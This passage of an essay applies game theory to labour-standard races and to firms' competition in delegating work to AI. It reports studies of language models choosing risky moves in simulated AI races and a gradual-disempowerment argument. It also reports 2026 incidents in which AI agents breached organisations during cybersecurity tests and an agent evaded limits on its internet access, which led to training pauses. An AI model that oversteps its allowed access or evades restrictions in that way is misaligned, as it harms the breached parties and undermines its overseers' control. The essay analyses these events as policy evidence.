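| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
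| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Pham and colleagues also grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two, a difference that averages don't show. If many firms relied on the same model, they could all make the same choice at once, whether safe or unsafe.

Small changes in the instructions could also affect how often a model chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, these figures rose to 63 and 50 per cent, so the model chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last.

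These results do not show that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the players' positions only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. They did not report this test for the seven models in the table. They describe their findings as exploratory, and the figures could change with different prompts or newer models.

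### Harm that arrives slowly

In all these models, players know that a particular choice could lead to a particular disaster. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence in which people never face such a choice. They argue that people influence institutions partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

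If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would lose much of the power they have from spending money and going on strike. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further delegation.

In the milder version of this future, people become richer but make a smaller share of economic decisions, and growth hides that loss. In the more severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think either could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

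Their argument explains how the harm could happen, but not how likely it is. One reason for doubt is that workers' share of national income stayed close to 60 per cent through a century of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may become better than people at nearly all mental work. If it doesn't, people will keep much of their bargaining power, and the harm may never happen. People could also keep some influence by owning the companies that use AI, though owners would have far more than everyone else.

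Even a wholesaler that found the argument convincing would have little reason to keep its buyers. Delegating their work would save their salaries immediately, and the wholesaler would keep the savings until the harm arrived. Delegating therefore stops paying only if *qD* > *W*, where *W* is now the saving, *D* is the harm to the wholesaler, and *q* is the probability of harm that its own decision adds. With *D* = 9*W*, *q* would have to exceed 11 per cent. If the harm is twenty years away and the wholesaler discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, *D* is worth only 3.4*W* today, and *q* would have to exceed 29 per cent. If the owners would also suffer only a tenth of the harm, delegating would pay for them even if *q* were 100 per cent.

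One wholesaler's decision adds almost nothing to the probability anyway. Suppose 1,000 firms each gain 1 by delegating. If they all do so, there is a 50 per cent chance that the harm will cost each of them 9 in twenty years, and if fewer do, the chance is proportionately lower. At the same discount rate, the expected loss when everyone delegates is 1.7 per firm, of which each firm's own decision contributes only 0.0017:

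| Share of the harm that owners count | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0 | 0 | −0.7 | −1.7 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| A tenth | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Deadlock |

The harm is the same in both rows. In the second, most of it falls on employees, the public and people not yet born rather than on the owners, who would vote against an agreement to prevent it. A greater danger would not make this an assurance game, because each firm adds the same small amount of risk whatever the others do. There could be a tipping point beyond which one more firm's decision makes a large difference, but firms can't see it and so can't respond to it.

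A government can decide for all the firms in its country, so if it counts the whole harm to its citizens, restraint may be in its interest. In a large economy, its decision could also change the total risk considerably. But it would have to accept slower growth now to prevent a harm that might become visible only after several elections.

### Who can object, and when

Workers notice the harm from weak labour standards much sooner than people notice the harm from competition in AI delegation. A garment worker knows when the factory demands more T-shirts an hour, and a munitions worker knows when the working week gets longer. Workers can describe the harm, show who caused it and refuse to work. Factory owners feel the effect of a strike immediately because they can't produce without workers.

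Where workers can vote and organise, more of *D* falls on people whose anger the government has reason to fear. This gives the government a political reason not to defect, and can make it prefer restraint even when exporters do not.

That protection has often been incomplete. Children cannot vote, and some governments suppress the unions that would represent adult workers. Public pressure on Sialkot's football industry seems to have achieved more than its child workers could have on their own. Consumers and campaigners abroad may help, but they can only object to conditions they hear about.

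A law can reverse much of the damage from weak labour standards. Bangladesh raised its minimum wage in 2023, for example, although workers lost part of the gain to a faster pace of work. A legislature can also shorten the working week or reopen a closed union office. It can protect other children from missing school, even though it cannot give back the years a child has already missed. The people and institutions needed to repair the damage usually survive a labour-standard race.

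Delegation could weaken those institutions before people ask them for help. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If a later law required human buyers, few people might then be able to do the job. People would also find it harder to get such a law passed, because they would have less power to strike and matter less as taxpayers.

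Part of the harm from delegating to AI is as visible as a wage cut. Displaced workers, who bear most of the loss in the layoff model, know at once that they have lost their jobs. They can vote for politicians who promise to slow automation, and a rule that protected their jobs would also preserve some human influence.

But the obvious remedies, higher labour standards and a generous basic income, could leave the slower problem of people being removed from decisions unchanged or make it worse. Higher standards make people more expensive relative to AI systems, which Kulveit and colleagues say face few equivalent rules. If an AI system costs 80 per cent of a wage, and a new standard adds 10 per cent to labour costs, the saving from delegation rises from 20 to 30 per cent of the original wage. A generous basic income would make losing a job less painful, so voters might have little reason to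 object as firms and ministries kept removing people from decisions.

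## Whether a defector can be answered, and what players have done

In most of the games so far, each player chooses once. Governments and firms choose again every year, so a country that bans child labour can respond when a rival lifts its ban, and a wholesaler that employs buyers can respond when a competitor dismisses its buyers. A player that expects such a response may choose not to defect, even in a prisoners' dilemma.

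### When the future is worth enough

Suppose two players repeat the prisoners' dilemma, and each restrains itself until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player that defects first gains T − R in that round and loses R − P in every round afterwards. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the current one. This is below 1 because players would rather have a gain sooner, and because the game may end. The later losses are worth *δ*(R − P)/(1 − *δ*) today, which is at least as much as the gain if

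*δ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, rivals' responses can deter a defector only if players give the future a weight of at least 1/3 when T = 4, or about 0.89 when T = 20. Suppose the payoffs are yearly amounts and players discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Rivals could then take about 22 years to respond and still deter a defector if T = 4, but only a little over two years if T = 20.

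Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a player that expects its rival to defect every time still does best to defect. The table shows the total payoffs when T = 4, S = 0 and *δ* = 0.9, for players who choose between the rule above and defecting in every round:

| | B restrains until A defects | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains until B defects** | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
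| **A always defects** | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

These payoffs are ordered as in an assurance game. A should begin with restraint if it thinks the chance that B will follow the same rule is more than about 6 per cent. If *δ* is only 0.4, this threshold rises to 75 per cent. Trust therefore matters in a repeated prisoners' dilemma too, and players in the two games can behave in much the same way.

None of this works if a single defection brings a decisive advantage. The defector then gets 4 in every round instead of 3, its rivals can never respond, and the more it cares about the future, the more it wants to defect. If a defection has only a probability *q* of being decisive, and rivals otherwise respond as before, restraint requires

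*δ* ≥ (T − R)/[(T − P)(1 − *q*)].

When T = 4, a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage raises the necessary weight from 1/3 to 2/3, and no weight is enough once the chance reaches two-thirds. When T = 20, no weight is enough once the chance exceeds about 10.5 per cent. A small chance of winning permanently can therefore end restraint if defecting is also very profitable in the meantime.

### Answering a country that cuts its standards

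Countries usually have time to respond to another country's cut in labour standards. Factories take years to move, and Bangladesh took more than two decades to triple its share of the European Union's cotton T-shirt imports. A country that drops a protection can also restore it.

Governments may be less patient than countries. Suppose a government has an even chance of losing office in four years and doesn't care what happens after it leaves. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it gives the next four-year term a weight of about 0.41. This weight is enough to sustain restraint when T = 4, but far too little when T = 20.

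Hyde doubts that a country can usefully respond to another's lower labour standards by lowering its own. If Bangladesh broke an agreement by letting children work, he argues, India would accomplish nothing by doing the same. Menashe argues that labour rights have value in themselves, so a government could hardly justify cutting them just to retaliate.

Hyde's claim is too strong if the countries are competing for investment. In the earlier example, three countries compete for investment worth 30. If Bangladesh alone allows child labour, it gets all 30. If India then does the same while Pakistan keeps its ban, India and Bangladesh get 15 each. India's response halves what Bangladesh gets, but it also harms Indian children. A government that cares enough about them will not carry out a threat to respond this way, and if Bangladesh knows this, the threat will not deter it.

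Responding to a defector through trade would spare the children. Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger, in *It's a Question of Market Access*, explain trade agreements as a way out of a prisoners' dilemma over tariffs. When a country raises a tariff by a dollar, the price its consumers pay usually rises by less than a dollar, and foreign exporters absorb the rest. Each government ignores that foreign loss and sets its tariffs too high. An agreement lets governments cut tariffs together, and each complies because the other could retaliate by raising its tariffs again.

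A lower labour standard can undermine such a bargain. Suppose country A cuts its tariff on shirts from $3 to $1 in return for a similar cut by country B. A then relaxes its factory rules, which saves its shirt makers $2 a shirt. B's exporters are now at about the same disadvantage as before the agreement.

Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), B may be able to bring a "non-violation complaint" even if A has broken no rule. B would have to show that A had made a concession and then reduced its value through a later measure that B could not reasonably have expected. Bagwell and colleagues think a relaxed labour standard could qualify. But under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, all but one of these cases involved subsidies. If B's complaint succeeded, the WTO would recommend a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", a term no ruling had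 defined, but A would not have to restore its factory rules.

One arrangement in Bagwell and Staiger's *The Simple Economics of Labor Standards and the GATT* (1999) lets a government change its tariff after negotiations and its trading partner respond with a tariff that stabilises export prices. Hyde objects to the paper on the grounds that WTO members may not raise tariffs because a partner has low labour standards, and that this is what people have been fighting over. He is right that current rules don't provide a simple right to retaliate, but the paper is partly about what the rules could be.

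The child-labour example poses a different difficulty because India, Pakistan and Bangladesh compete mainly for export sales. India cannot punish Bangladesh with a tariff on footballs it doesn't buy. The countries that do buy them could impose one, but their shoppers benefit from the low price. According to Bagwell and colleagues, an agreement among exporters to raise standards could cost importing countries more than the exporters gain. That part of their argument leaves out any concern people abroad have for the children.

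They would rather make high standards less costly to adopt. A government that raised its standards could subsidise its exports to keep its firms competitive, but WTO rules restrict such subsidies and poor countries may be unable to afford them. An importing country could instead lower its tariff in return for the higher standard. In the Bangladeshi T-shirt example, the lower estimate of a living wage would raise the factory price from $2.00 to $2.34. If the importing country had charged a 17 per cent tariff on the $2.00 shirt, it could abolish the tariff and the shirt would still cost $2.34 after customs.

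This would raise S, because Bangladesh could pay the higher wage alone without losing its price advantage. Nobody would need to punish a defector. But the importing government would lose 34 cents of revenue per shirt, and Bagwell and colleagues warn that such bargains are complicated and may not benefit both sides.

### Trade without an end date, and a signal to follow

Menashe proposes two ways to sustain cooperation on labour standards. One is what she calls indeterminate play, in which states keep dealing with one another and don't know when they will stop. If they knew which round would be the last, each would defect in it, because nobody could respond afterwards. Expecting this, they would also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Menashe thinks the agreement that created the WTO makes play indeterminate, because it allows countries to withdraw but sets no end date.

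Menashe cites the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community. Its drafters left social policy largely to national governments because they assumed that trade itself would raise labour standards. She thinks trade is less likely to do so today, when trading partners differ more in wealth and power.

She argues that a strong state and a weak one are playing chicken, which she calls hawk-dove, with T = 3, R = 2, S = 0 and P = −1. A weak state that answers aggression with aggression gets −1 instead of 0, so a strong state doesn't expect it to fight back, however often they meet. As evidence of unequal power, she cites Joseph Stiglitz's finding that rich countries charged poor countries tariffs four times as high as those they charged one another.

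That figure shows that rich countries can obtain favourable trade terms, but the aggressive act here is protecting a market, not weakening labour standards. A poor country may have little influence in trade negotiations and still win orders away from a richer one by undercutting its wages. Menashe's chicken game therefore explains trade bargaining better than it does the labour-standard race.

Menashe's other proposal is a correlating device, a public signal that recommends a choice to each player. Each player does best to follow its recommendation if it expects the others to follow theirs. A traffic light does this for drivers at a crossroads, and she thinks ILO conventions could do it for governments.

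A signal of this kind can help in an assurance game, or in a repeated prisoners' dilemma where players need to agree on what counts as defection. Like an unenforced promise, it cannot solve a prisoners' dilemma that players face only once. Menashe suggests that a correlating device can also change the payoffs, but to do that it would need penalties or rewards, and the ILO has few of either.

Menashe's account of who could detect violations is more persuasive. The ILO depends heavily on governments' reports about themselves, and a government that has weakened enforcement has a strong reason to hide it. Independent trade unions want employers in their own country to obey the rules, which is also what competing countries want. If Bangladeshi unions can report violations freely, India has more reason to trust Bangladesh. The unions can also respond to a defection by striking, long before a foreign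 government could respond.

Unions can do this only where governments allow them to operate, and suppressing them is a way of defecting. A union that fears its factory will close may also accept a lower standard and keep quiet about it.

### Answering a firm or ministry that delegates

Delegating to AI can remove the people who might have raised the alarm, so a wholesaler may not learn that a competitor has dismissed its buyers until its own customers start to leave.

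It can then respond in kind much more easily than India can respond to child labour, because it can buy similar software. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The table shows how large T could be before a firm would defect, if R = 3 and P = 1 are yearly payoffs and firms discount the future at 15 per cent a year:

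| Time before rivals respond | Restraint can last if T is no more than |
|---|---|
| Four months | 45 |
| One year | 16 |
| Five years | 5 |

If rivals took four months to catch up, a firm would need to gain at a rate 15 times its payoff from mutual restraint for defecting to be worthwhile. If they can catch up that quickly, a prisoners' dilemma over delegation should be easier to escape than a single-round model suggests.

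The comparison with open models probably makes responding look too easy. Open models may let a rival match the software, but the rival also has to change how its staff work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output took ten months to nearly double after management set its target. Four months could also be long enough for a ministry to win a short war.

Repetition could in principle help ten firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model cooperate. In the earlier example, T = 34.4, R = 0 and P = −16, so the threat of retaliation would deter defection only if each firm gave the future a weight of at least 0.68. At a 15 per cent discount rate, that allows rivals about two years and nine months to respond. But rivals would first have to notice the defection, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think would be difficult.

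Repetition cannot help once AI is cheap enough to put the owners in deadlock, because a rival's threat to automate in response does not deter a firm that would rather both automate than neither.

Returning to restraint after a mistake is also harder in AI delegation than with labour standards. Bangladesh could end a dispute by reinstating its child-labour ban, and India could then reinstate its own. But a wholesaler that has dismissed its buyers cannot easily replace them. Rivals may deter a wholesaler from automating by threatening to automate permanently themselves. If they wrongly suspect it of automating and carry out the threat, nobody can easily undo the result.

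Agreements in simulated races to build advanced AI have also been hard to maintain. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. In the version described, two teams represent states and two represent technology companies, and each team commits to its actions without knowing what the others will do that turn. Agreements between states came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. The paper draws on the recollections of three facilitators, who ran the game mainly to teach people about AI risks. The findings show how people imagine such agreements might fail, but provide no direct evidence about the gradual delegation of work.

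### Cuts that followed cuts

If governments weaken labour standards only when they see or expect cuts elsewhere, they are more likely to be in an assurance game than in a one-shot prisoners' dilemma.

*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) tested whether labour standards in 148 developing countries moved together between 1985 and 2002. It used an index that records 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as the right to strike or join a union. The index covers both laws and how governments and employers treat workers, but leaves out minimum wages and working conditions.

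They estimated how each country's score was affected by the average score of all the others, weighted by the size of their economies, after allowing for the country's income, trade, politics and previous standards. If the average elsewhere fell by one point, the country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere, of one standard deviation, reduced it by 3.8 per cent.

An effect of 0.41 would amplify a general decline but would not drive standards to the bottom. If outside pressure directly lowered every country's score by 1 point, their responses to one another would bring each one's total fall that year to about 1.7 points. Because the model also links each year's standards to the previous year's, later years could be affected too.

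The link was clearer for practices than for laws. Governments seem to have competed more by failing to enforce workers' rights than by repealing them. Ratifying the two main ILO conventions on union rights was associated with better laws but worse practices. India would therefore be unwise to rely on Bangladesh's signature without checking what happened in its factories.

Countries with low standards responded most strongly to one another. A typical fall in the scores of the others in that group reduced a country's own score by 5.1 per cent. Among countries with higher standards, overall scores were not significantly linked, and practices had only a small link. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), the published version of the study, covers 135 countries over 17 years and also finds that standards move together.

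These results fit an assurance game better than a prisoners' dilemma played only once. But players in a repeated prisoners' dilemma would also respond to cuts by making their own. Davies and Vadlamannati also point out that governments might respond to one another just because politicians believe that lower standards attract investors.

The link is also in serious statistical doubt, because it turned strongly negative when Davies and Vadlamannati compared countries only with the average for the same year. They argue that this comparison is biased because each country is left out of its rivals' average, so a country with high standards automatically faces a lower average than a country with low standards. They may be right, but their positive result then depends heavily on changes over time. Standards were falling almost everywhere, and a common cause could have produced some of that decline.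 Their best reply is that groups of countries with similar downward trends responded to one another to different degrees.

The study's regional results also offer little support for the football example, a race among India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The positive link was strongest in Latin America and the Middle East. In Asia the link was negative, and it was not significant when China and India were left out.

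Governments may also treat some labour rights differently from others. Messerschmidt and Janz (2020), in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, argue that developing countries tend to give in to international pressure to improve labour rights only when protecting those rights has no direct cost. This would fit a harmony game, or something close to it, for inexpensive rights and a prisoners' dilemma or an assurance game for costly ones.

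A government could give clearer evidence by ratifying a convention on the condition that named competitors ratify it too. This would show that it feared restraining itself alone but would accept a common rule. It wouldn't prove that the game was an assurance game, since a government in a prisoners' dilemma would also prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, and might hope to cheat later. Its behaviour after its competitors had complied would be better evidence than the condition.

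### Pauses, pledges and talks about AI

Recent evidence about AI comes mostly from companies that build advanced models, whose choices differ from those of a wholesaler or ministry that uses the models. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

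This suggests that Anthropic expected to lose by pausing alone in a close race, so P > S. That is true in both a prisoners' dilemma and an assurance game, so the change does not show whether Anthropic would keep racing if its competitors credibly agreed to stop.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year without waiting for an agreement. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

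Anthropic had its own reasons for caution. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It suspended external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

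In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to an agent that evaded restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

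For those weeks, the companies' behaviour fits a harmony game better than an assurance game. Each seems to have decided that stopping was better for it than continuing, whatever its rival did. The pauses followed the companies' own incidents, which could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so they are weak evidence that either company trusted the other.

The incidents are evidence about delegation, since they happened when companies gave agents tasks and tools without controlling the agents well enough. A wholesaler might likewise stop using software that ordered far too much stock. But a two-week pause also gives up only about a ninth of a four-month lead, so a company could be in harmony over a pause of that length and in a prisoners' dilemma over one that lasted a year.

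Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among them on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

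Anthropic was thus willing to take an inexpensive step alone, but wanted others to join it in slowing down. Companies in either an assurance game or a prisoners' dilemma would behave like this, and independent evaluators would help in both. They could reassure a company that its rival had slowed down, or reveal a violation soon enough for the company to respond. If one company sped up after evaluators confirmed that the other had slowed down, its behavior would be much better evidence of a prisoners' dilemma than either chief executive's statement.

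President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). Taken literally, this suggests deadlock, in which his government would rather race than have both countries hold back. But a president who wanted both countries to slow down and doubted that China would might say the same thing, because admitting he wanted a slowdown could weaken his negotiating position.

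On 25 September his government did announce a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and a dialogue on superintelligence that was to continue by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two governments can want such a channel even if both intend to race, because neither gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. The channel is therefore consistent with deadlock over the pace of development and a shared interest in avoiding war. It would not limit how many decisions either country's firms and ministries hand to AI.
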